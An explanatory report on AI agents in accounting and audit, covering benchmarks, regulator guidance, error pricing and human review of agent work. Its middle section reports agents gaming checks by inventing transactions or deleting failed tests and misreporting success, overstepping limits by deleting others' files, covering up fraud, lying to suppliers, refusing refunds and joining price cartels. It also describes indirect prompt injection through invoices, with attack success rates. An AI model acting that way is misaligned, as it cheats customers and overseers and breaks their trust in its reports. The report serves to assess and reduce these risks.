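| Completeness of the journal entries | 94.5% | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 68.2% | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56.1% | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54.2% | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 52.1% | 3–5 hours |
| Risk testing of journal entries | 16.9% | 6–10 hours |
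| Revenue | 7.6% | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 4.2% | 6–10 hours |

Checking that the file of journal entries is complete mostly involves comparing totals. Risk testing is much closer to finding misstatements, because it means finding the suspicious entries in that file and judging whether the evidence supports them. Scores for risk testing varied widely around the average, with Claude Opus 5.5 meeting 97.1% of the criteria and some other models meeting about 80%.

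Auditors reviewed the agents' mistakes, some of which weakened the audit itself. Agents checked customers' payments against a report the client had prepared, when they should have used the bank statement. When asked to test events after the year-end without the necessary records, some tested transactions from the year itself instead of reporting that they couldn't do the work. A partner who sees the finished workpaper may think the later events were tested. Agents also gave up when information wasn't in the most obvious document, or added figures to a table without noticing that its total would then wrongly include them.

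Agents can find some of these errors in each other's work. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the same completed workpapers to check. At the start, 28.9% of the workpapers were fully right. Claude Opus 5.5's corrections raised that share to 62.2%. The other models raised it to between 33% and 47%, and some workpapers got worse.

These results are better evidence about testing than about choosing what to test. The agents received an audit plan and a risk assessment, so people had already made most of the decisions about what to test. The agents typically finished in 7 to 12 minutes, but the time estimates for human auditors leave out the time a senior spends reviewing and correcting. The study does not report an accuracy rate for people. A pass also covers only about ten checks per workpaper, so an agent could pass with an error elsewhere.

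Auditors also have to judge estimates, such as how much stock will never sell. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), nine models read case files in which the evidence supported one figure, while management and the audit team each had a different one. In 371 of 432 first attempts (86%), the model's estimate was at or very near the supported figure. Of the other 61 answers, 36 matched management's figure, which is the one the auditor is supposed to test. Another 23 matched the audit team's expectation, and two matched neither.

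Some newer tests use real company filings. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses original and corrected accounts, along with US enforcement cases, to test whether models can tell where a company's profit really came from, whether management's commentary is misleading and what type of fraud took place. *Herculean* (2026) includes 67 problems from US filings in which agents must work out which figures to compare. Real filings make the tests more realistic in one way, but a model may have read about a well-known fraud during training. Filings also contain mostly totals, so these tests can't show whether an agent would notice a false invoice.

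### Choosing contracts in the FRC's example

The FRC's guidance includes a detailed example of a tool that chooses what to test. A hypothetical audit firm wants to find the sales contracts for which the client is most likely to have recorded revenue wrongly. The tool follows a fixed workflow:

1. It divides each contract into numbered passages so that the model can cite them.
2. A language model extracts the passages that might indicate risk. Some indicators are clear, such as a refund clause or an unusually long term.
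3. The model evaluates the passages that need judgement, for example whether two promises in a contract are really separate.
4. Ordinary software adds up a risk score for each contract.
5. The tool selects every contract with a score above a threshold.
6. The auditor tests those contracts, and can see which indicators led to each selection.

Suppose a software maker sells a three-year licence with installation for $300,000, and the customer can claim a refund during the first year. The FRC doesn't give any weights, but the firm might assign three points to the refund clause, one to the length, and three to installation that the customer can't use separately from the software. The contract scores seven. With a threshold of five, the tool selects it. The FRC lists four ways in which the tool's output can be deficient, and each could make it miss this contract:

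| What goes wrong | How the contract escapes |
|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the wrong content | It doesn't mention refunds, so the score is 4 |
| The model doesn't extract the right content | It overlooks the refund clause in an appendix, so the score is 4 |
| The model evaluates a passage wrongly | It decides that installation is a separate service, so the score is 4 |
| The weights or threshold are wrong | A refund clause earns only one point, so the score is 5, which isn't above the threshold |

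The model can refer a decision to the auditor when its confidence is low, but in the first case nothing prompts it to, and in the second it may not detect that it has missed anything. By default, nobody reviews the classification of each contract. The auditor only checks that the overall selection fits what they know about the client. The FRC accepts this because the firm has tested the tool on a range of contracts, and it considers those results a good proxy for real use. They are a good proxy only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the test.

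The audit itself gives the auditor only limited evidence of such failures. Testing will show the auditor that the tool has selected harmless contracts, but not that it has missed contracts it should have selected, because those go untested. A lower threshold would catch more of them but require more testing. The firm could also test a small random sample of the contracts below the threshold. This isn't part of the FRC's example, but it would give the firm direct evidence of what the tool misses.

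The FRC calls the selected contracts a sample, but contracts below the threshold have no chance of selection, so an auditor can't project the results to all contracts. The guidance also warns that auditors might run tests that don't match a contract's risks, or assume they have no responsibility for the contracts the tool left out. Auditors must stay alert for signs that the omitted contracts are riskier than expected. A firm that overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts will also overestimate how much assurance it has obtained.

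### The price of a missed error and a false alarm

Whether an agent's extra findings are worth having depends on what a missed error and a false alarm cost. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, put both in money. Their test, malha, generates a year of records for a fictional Brazilian company, including invoices, a ledger, scanned documents and the electronic files that the company submits to the tax authority. A program then plants defects, such as a private expense in the company's books. The expected loss from an audit is

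*L* = Σ *E*(*d*) + *c* × *n*

The sum covers every defect *d* that the auditor missed, and *E*(*d*) is the expected cost of missing it under Brazilian law. The number of false findings is *n*, and each costs *c*, which is R$250 (250 Brazilian reais) of professional time. For a private expense of value *v*, the company would owe 1.75 times *v* if the tax authority audited it, because of a 75% fine. The expected cost is therefore

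*E* = *p* × 1.75 × *v*

where *p* is the chance of a tax audit. Missing a private expense of R$40,000 costs R$10,500 if *p* is 15%, as much as 42 false alarms. If *p* is 5%, it costs only as much as 14. Both *p* and *c* are assumptions, and some of the results depend on them.

The first of three studies compared two agents with a rules engine. The better agent found 57.8% of the defects that needed judgement, for which the engine had no rules. But it also found only 57.8% of the mechanical defects, such as duplicate postings, which the engine caught at 93% of the companies. The engine's average loss was R$9,140, compared with R$12,331 and R$13,955 for the agents. The agents could have run the engine as one of their tools, but in about 40% of their attempts they used up all their tool calls without reporting anything.

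Theodoro and Theodoro then ran the rules automatically before the agent started, and later added four more. The third study used 60 new companies. The table shows the average loss when the scanned documents were hard to read.

| Method | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| Report nothing | R$26,430 |
| Original rules, then an agent that looks at the scans | R$7,458 |
| Stronger rules, using ordinary text recognition | R$4,514 |
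| The same stronger rules, then an agent | R$3,835 |
| Stronger rules, after software straightens and cleans the scans | R$2,059 |
| Stronger rules, after a language model transcribes each page | R$682 |

Adding an agent to the stronger rules reduced the average loss by R$679, but the margin of error includes zero. Across the 60 companies, the agent added 9 true findings, which saved about R$71,500, and 123 false ones, which cost R$30,750. The average is misleading because a few large catches account for most of the gain. Adding the agent reduced the loss for nine companies, increased it for 45 and made no difference for six. The gain would disappear if each false alarm cost more than about R$581, which an audit firm with expensive staff could easily reach. The agent was told in its prompt that it would pay nothing for a rejected finding, which may have encouraged false alarms.

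### Why transcribing pages worked better

The same language model was much more useful when it only transcribed the pages. The rules then found 121 of the 123 planted defects, as many as they found with perfect text. This combination cost less than the hybrid for 54 companies and the same for the other six.

The rules had been failing because they didn't have accurate text from the documents. If text recognition garbles the total on a scanned invoice, for example, a rule can't compare it with the ledger. Transcription solves this problem, and the rules then apply the same checks to every page. The agent had to choose which scans to look at within a limit of 25 tool calls, and it saw them at reduced resolution. It also had to judge for itself what was wrong, and each judgement could produce a false alarm.

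The result probably overstates what rules can do in a real audit. The program that planted the defects and the rules used to find them shared a list of keywords, so the rules were almost certain to succeed if the text was accurate. The third study also put the agent at a disadvantage by using one inexpensive model with one prompt and running it once per company. A stronger agent might raise fewer false alarms. The comparison did not include a human accountant.

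Theodoro and Theodoro are unusually open about these weaknesses. They withdrew two earlier claims and describe the rest as exploratory:

| Result | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found many defects that the rules missed in the first study | Exploratory | The agents could open a file that revealed the types of planted defect, and most of the runs that the researchers inspected had done so |
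| An agent that looks at poor scans beats simple rules | Withdrawn as a general claim | Companies with more defects in their scans also had more scans, which could have been a clue. The advantage disappeared when every company had 20 |
| Looking at poor scans works better than reading the text extracted from them | Withdrawn as a general claim | This advantage also disappeared with the new companies |
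| The hybrid's 9 true and 123 false findings, and the success of transcription | Exploratory | The program that verifies the planted defects confirmed only 121 of 123, and the study's own plan required all of them |

The withdrawn claims may still be true, since the new results are too uncertain to show the opposite.

To test whether an agent can find defects that nobody wrote a rule for, Theodoro and Theodoro reworded four types of defect to avoid the rules' keywords. On 30 companies with clear scans, the agent's average loss was R$7,912, compared with R$15,426 for the stronger rules. But the whole advantage came from 15 delivery stamps that showed the month as a word instead of a number. The agent read all of them and the rules read none. A programmer could fix the rules by adding another date format.

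For the three types of defect whose meaning was harder to recognise, the rules found none of the 45 defects and the agent found 20. The agent recognised 14 of 15 receipts for leisure spending on business trips, but only 2 of 15 private expenses in the ledger.

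## Do agents cheat, conceal or obey planted instructions when they handle money?

Most of the errors described so far have been honest mistakes, such as misreading a lease or missing a refund clause. An agent can also go wrong in ways that look more like fraud. It can make a check pass without doing the work, hide a loss or someone else's crime, or follow an instruction that an outsider has planted in an invoice. Honest mistakes usually leave the documents intact for a reviewer to compare, but an agent that invents a transaction or deletes a message changes the evidence.

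### Passing a check without doing the work

The models in AccountingBench invented transactions to make a ledger reconcile. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and scores each model by its average rate of cheating across the scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of conduct that count as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

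| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four models with openly available weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, which matters to firms that run a model on their own computers to keep client data private. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between scores mean little. A model can also have a low average and still cheat often in a particular scenario. If it always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, it would score 4%.

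In Faisal's IT example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The bookkeeping equivalent would be an agent that clears old unmatched payments by writing them all off, including one that a colleague is investigating. Bookkeeping offers many opportunities like this because many tasks end with a difference that should be zero. But the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a bookkeeping agent would cheat.

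Clear instructions help keep agents from taking unintended shortcuts. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told that its ability to play chess was being tested. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that asked the model to rely on its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. In bookkeeping, "List every difference you can't explain" leaves less room for a false entry than a similarly loose instruction such as "Make the ledger agree with the bank".

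Explicitly banning cheating doesn't always prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after being warned.

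Asking the agent about its conduct afterwards is also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took banned shortcuts in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked about it, they called their cheating wrong less than half the time. The institute used another language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

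### Hiding fraud, lying to suppliers and refusing refunds

In 2023, the AI safety group Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The model traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Newer experiments use stronger models and often much longer tasks.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests whether an agent will hide a fraud when its boss asks. The agent monitors employees' messages and can send and delete them. It sees that an employee has found evidence of fraud and plans to confront the chief executive before going to the authorities. The chief executive then harms the employee and asks the agent to delete the evidence. Some agents complied, covering up both the fraud and the violence.

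This experiment measures obedience more than initiative, because the request comes from the head of the company and the prompt includes a template for deleting messages. Obedience is still a weakness in accounting. Managers can override controls, and one obstacle is a bookkeeper who refuses to help or later tells an auditor.

Agents can also deceive people without any such request. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes six solo runs by each of the three models and four games in which they competed. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was already in the model's context or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

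The table includes two earlier models for comparison. Some details about Claude Opus 5 come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average final balance, from $500 | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
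| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that called for refunds, proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made hiding duplicate shipments a policy in its notes, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

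In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Human buyers bluff too, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would invent a price list for an auditor.

Keeping uncharged goods and refusing refunds affect the accounts more directly. A bank balance doesn't include what the company owes for unbilled goods or refunds, so an agent scored on that balance can raise its score by not paying. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, quotes an end-of-year review in which Claude Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes. A company that judges an agent by month-end cash would create the same incentive. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model can do well on this measure without lying.

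The competitive games put extra pressure on the models. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests, quotes a prompt from an earlier round that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. In the games with Claude Opus 5, the agents could write to a management address. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they were always told management might or might not act on their report, and that management never intervened. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts are a poor measure of honesty because some of the agreements were to fix prices, which competition law generally forbids.

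Newer models aren't always more honest. In May 2026, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, although earlier Claude models had lied. The following month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competing quote. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. A company that has tested an agent's honesty should therefore repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model.

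Agents may also lie on a user's behalf. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six agents tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the refund deadline, with simulated recipients answering their emails. Claude Fable 5.1 falsely blamed the late request on the illness of the user's mother, and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks. A single scenario can't establish a general rate of lying, but an agent that chases unpaid invoices or disputes bills would also be making statements in its employer's name.

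### Instructions planted in a supplier's document

A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it can't always tell which sentences to obey. If an invoice contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Older payment software is much less vulnerable because it takes an amount or account number from a fixed field and ignores the rest of the page.

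An agent in accounts payable is a particularly attractive target for planted instructions because it reads documents from outsiders and may also be able to pay them. An agent that can't make payments could only mislead whoever makes them.

The largest published test in 2025 was a month-long competition organised by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to make agents based on 22 models break their rules, and 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The scenarios were not specific to accounting, but Zou, Lin and colleagues include illicit financial actions among the violations. Towards AI, a technology blog, reports a 15.9% success rate for prohibited actions. That rate must be calculated differently, because all four of the blog's category rates are well above 3.4%.

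An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 50% chance of at least one success, and 100 give 97%. Towards AI reports that nearly all the agents failed within 100 attempts. The participants were competing for prizes, so they probably tried harder than a typical dishonest supplier. But a document that works against one company's agent may also work against other companies' agents that use the same model.

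Resistance to attacks still varies widely between models. In a Gray Swan competition in November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These competitions also collect attacks that users type in directly, so the rates cover more than planted instructions. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

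Faisal reports that on Gray Swan's separate benchmark for planted instructions, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, although they cheated more than the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. A company choosing a model for accounts payable therefore needs to look at scores for both cheating and resistance to planted instructions.

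Choosing a more resistant model lowers the risk, but a company can also keep the text of an invoice from determining the payment. The model might extract only the invoice number, the amount and the supplier's name. A rules engine can then compare the amount with the purchase order and take the bank details from an approved list of suppliers. If a supplier asks to change its bank details, an employee can call a number already on file to confirm. A planted sentence might still make the model extract the wrong amount, but it couldn't redirect the payment to a new account. Limiting the agent's payment rights would further reduce the possible loss.

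These checks also help against ordinary scams, which need no planted instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the model that showed no deception in the vending simulation, but it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Claude Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".

### From simulations to real finance systems

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes Andon Labs' vending test of Claude Fable 5.2, which recalled the paper behind the simulation. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, and came twelfth. This suspicion could bias the results in either direction, because a model might behave better if it thinks it is being watched, or worse if it thinks the customers aren't real.

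Results also depend on the situation. TechFeed reports that, five days before Andon Labs published the vending results, Anthropic's own audit found less deception in Claude Opus 5 than in its other recent models. Both findings can be right, because the audit and the vending games tested the model in different situations. GPT-6 Astra never lied to a supplier, but it didn't disclose that it had used a chess engine. Simulations can show that a model is capable of certain misconduct, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a company's accounts department.

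Some tests use real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. The results so far are sales and losses, such as four sales and a $177 loss for a business called Santa Picked Up. These figures don't show whether the agents dealt honestly with customers.

Better evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use comes from software development. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of misrepresenting success appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. If bookkeeping agents severely misrepresented their work in 2% of monthly closes, a firm with 50 clients would have about one such case a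 month. This is not a forecast, because coding and bookkeeping involve different tasks and checks.

Practitioners' accounts are anecdotes, which can suggest what to test for but can't show how common misconduct is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, a source that leaves out most successes because people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked. A language model classified 217 of the reports as reward hacking and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, but nobody has verified the incidents. Within the profession, Gaetano (2026), in *Rogue agents*, asked AI specialists about times when an agent did something they didn't want, and how they fixed it.

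*Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on more closely examined cases, though some come from tests rather than ordinary use. In 25 incidents, the agent overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A finance department can rely on such monitoring only if the agent can't change the logs and somebody reads them.

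## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

An agent's logs and journal entries help catch mistakes only if somebody reads them. How many mistakes a reviewer finds depends on what they compare the entries with, how much time they have, and how readily they trust the agent.

### Reading, tracing and redoing

A reviewer can read the finished work, trace each figure to a document, or redo the work without looking at the agent's answer. If an agent records a year of insurance entirely in December, reading the entry won't reveal the error, and tracing it to the invoice helps only if the reviewer checks the period of cover. A reviewer who redoes the entry has to decide which months the premium belongs to, and so is much more likely to find the error.

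To find missing costs, the reviewer has to start from the documents, as the earlier table of errors and checks showed. Reviewers need to be more suspicious of balancing entries, because an agent may attach an unrelated invoice to one. They have to check that the document belongs to the transaction, not just that one is attached.

More thorough review reduces the time an agent saves. A bookkeeper who needs three minutes per entry takes 25 hours to record 500 entries. The review times below are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

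| Review | Time per entry | Time for 500 entries | Saved out of 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each entry | 15 seconds | 2 hours | 23 hours |
| Trace each entry to its document | 90 seconds | 12.5 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Redo each entry | 3 minutes | 25 hours | None |

If reviewing an agent's work takes a fraction *r* of the time needed to do it by hand, the agent can save at most 1 − *r* of that time, and the same staff can handle at most 1/*r* times as much work. If tracing every entry takes half as long as doing the work by hand, for example, the firm can at most double its output, however fast the agent is. A more accurate agent raises this limit only if the firm can safely check less.

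The firm could read everything but trace only the 50 largest entries and a random tenth of the other 450. That still saves about 20 hours. If the agent has misread one supplier's contract and got 100 small entries wrong, the random tenth will contain about ten of them. The random tenth will probably miss a single small error, which is usually tolerable. It also won't reveal a large cost that the agent left out.

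Finance teams seem to lose some of the time AI saves them to checking its work. *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* (Gaetano, 2026) reported this in July. In October, *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) covered a similar finding from Datarails, a finance software company.

### What happened when accountants used AI

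The best field evidence is *Human + AI in Accounting* (*Journal of Accounting Research*, 2026), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies that used AI-based accounting software. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the working paper at length. Nine of the accountants worked for a firm that partnered in the research, and almost all the others used that firm's software.

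Accountants who used AI closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner, in about two weeks instead of three. They cut the share of their time spent on data entry by 8.5 percentage points, which is about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and spent more time on client communication and quality assurance. They supported 55% more clients per week, although CFO Brew (2025) notes that they did not serve significantly more different clients overall.

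Choi and Xie also count the records of AI users as better because their general ledgers had 12% more accounts in use. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. This detail makes a ledger more informative if the amounts are in the right accounts. The number of accounts doesn't show whether they are, and having more accounts creates more ways to misclassify an amount. Closing the books quickly doesn't show that they are correct either.

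The software showed a confidence level for its output. Senior accountants stepped in when it dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept even answers marked as uncertain. A warning is therefore much less useful if the reviewer can't tell whether the answer is wrong. Experienced accountants were also more selective about where they used AI. Those with one standard deviation more experience used it 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, the kind of work agents later did worst on in APEX-Accounting.

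Most of these results compare accountants who chose to use AI with accountants who didn't, and better-organised firms may both adopt AI early and close their books quickly. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in the trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), where they describe a plan to randomly assign accountants to work with or without AI. In a pilot, those with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

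These results don't show how well a fully autonomous agent would do. The accountants used AI mainly for routine bookkeeping and could override it before an error went further, so the measured results include their corrections. An agent that finds its own documents, posts the entries and closes the month would remove many of these chances to correct errors, and the study doesn't show how many errors would then remain. The data also predate the agents of 2026, which may make fewer mistakes but take many more steps between human checks.

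### When reviewers accept a wrong answer

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into those where people follow bad advice and those where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An accountant who investigates only the entries an agent marked as doubtful risks the second kind of error.

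In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports, a task close to tracing figures in accounts. They thought the figures came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them. Participants who had to do extra work whenever they marked a figure as wrong accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors, and people sceptical of AI found errors more reliably.

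In many accounting systems, a reviewer can approve an entry with one click, but rejecting it means finding the right account, writing a reason and perhaps asking a client for a document. This tempts reviewers to approve entries they doubt. A company could reduce the temptation by letting reviewers mark an entry as doubtful with one click and giving the correction to somebody else.

The participants were members of the public working online, so trained accountants might do better. Studies of other professions give mixed evidence on that:

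- *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.
- More than 1,300 teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong mark in a 2026 experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought an AI system had given it.
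- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four without it used experts on tasks from their own field, and the evidence was much weaker in the other studies that did so. Many of the rest relied on online workers with no stake in the answer.

Experience seems to help reviewers, but not reliably. The size of the effect also depends on the task, the interface and whether reviewers have to answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An accountant who signs the work has more reason to check it than an online worker does, but no large experiment seems to have measured how many of an agent's errors accountants catch.

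Better agents may be harder to oversee. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. As a simple illustration, not taken from their research, suppose checking an entry costs a reviewer $1 of effort. To make checking worthwhile, the reward for each error found has to be at least $100 if one entry in 100 is wrong, and at least $1,000 if one in 1,000 is. Beck and colleagues found no consistent benefit from bonuses, so a firm probably shouldn't rely on money alone.

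Long use of AI might also make auditors less motivated. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that automating one task reduces the quality of an auditor's judgement on the next. This is still a hypothesis, which they propose to test in two experiments.

### When auditors trust AI too little

Reviewers can also reject good work, which wastes that work and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors from Dutch firms. Some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest. In the second experiment, another group wrote about their commute. All then worked through an audit case that included high-quality advice based largely on an AI system. Auditors who had written about their weaknesses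 were more likely to discount the advice severely, and those who had written about their strengths were less likely to. Moone calls the effects strong but gives neither their size nor the number of participants.

The researchers think that auditors who feel behind on AI become defensive and reject what it produces. Yamoah (2026), one of the researchers, suggests this explains why 88% of auditors in a survey by the audit software company Caseware said that AI tools risk undermining professional judgement. Feeling threatened may well be part of the reason, but auditors also have ordinary reasons to doubt tools that make mistakes. The advice in the experiments was good, so the experiments can't show whether confident auditors would also accept more bad advice.

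General worry about AI is also common. ICAS (2026), the Scottish accountants' professional body, found that 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could make errors or reach wrong decisions. Someone with that fear can still approve the entry in front of them. Firms need reviewers to doubt the right items, and a survey of attitudes doesn't measure whether they do.

### The 84% and the 26%

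A survey published in August 2026 seemed to show that executives trust AI despite evidence of its mistakes. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, and that 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Workiva sells financial reporting software with audit trails, so it benefits if companies worry about errors they can't trace.

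The survey polled 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 84% of executives were confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report, with 45% very confident and 39% somewhat confident. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 76% of practitioners, who are presumably closer to the work, were confident.

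Accounting Today calls this "likely a false confidence", but the two answers can be consistent, because an executive might know of one error and still think AI is usually right. If both questions went to the same executives, as few as 10% may have given both answers.

The 26% is a share of executives, so it also doesn't show how many errors there were, how large they were, or whether they were in the accounts. Several executives could have been describing the same error. But a company that never audits its use of AI would have nothing to report, so the true share with such errors could be higher. Errors do get past reviewers at large firms, as Deloitte Australia's refund for a government report shows, and a sizeable minority of the executives surveyed say it has happened to them.

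Small changes in wording greatly affect what these surveys appear to show. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that audits had caught the errors before they reached outsiders, which would suggest that review works, not that it fails. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reported on another survey, in which more than six in ten financial services professionals believed that such an error had reached a client. The headline presents this as a fact about most firms, but the survey measured what individual professionals believed. In the Datarails report, a vast majority of finance chiefs did not trust AI to produce material ready for the board, which is hard to reconcile with Workiva's 84% unless the answer depends heavily on the question.

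### Citations to source documents

An agent can attach to each figure a link to the invoice or contract clause behind it. This makes tracing faster, and some evidence from other fields suggests it should also make reviewers more careful. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem. A link that opens the invoice at the dates it covers makes checking easy, while a three-paragraph explanation of why the agent chose a particular month may only make the answer more persuasive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims, and it proposes checking sources separately from any statement of confidence.

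The links also have to be correct. In FinBalance's closer study, about half of the otherwise correct entries cited the wrong documents. No experiment seems to have tested whether accountants catch more errors when an agent cites its sources.

### Escalation of uncertain items

The agent, or software around it, can send doubtful items to a person and let the rest through. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) describes how PredictAP, an invoice-processing system, flags doubt separately for the vendor, the property and the ledger account, so a reviewer can see which field to check. If an agent makes five errors in 500 entries and four of them are among the 50 it is least sure of, tracing only those 50 takes 75 minutes, compared with 12.5 hours for all 500, but misses one error.

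This works only if the confidence scores separate good entries from bad ones. Developers often check whether scores are calibrated, meaning that entries with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. But an agent that gives every entry 99% and gets 99% of them right is perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer can't use its scores to find the five wrong entries in every 500. Agents can also be confident in entries that are wrong. The agent that left $23,500 of legal fees in the wrong account referred two other matters for later review.

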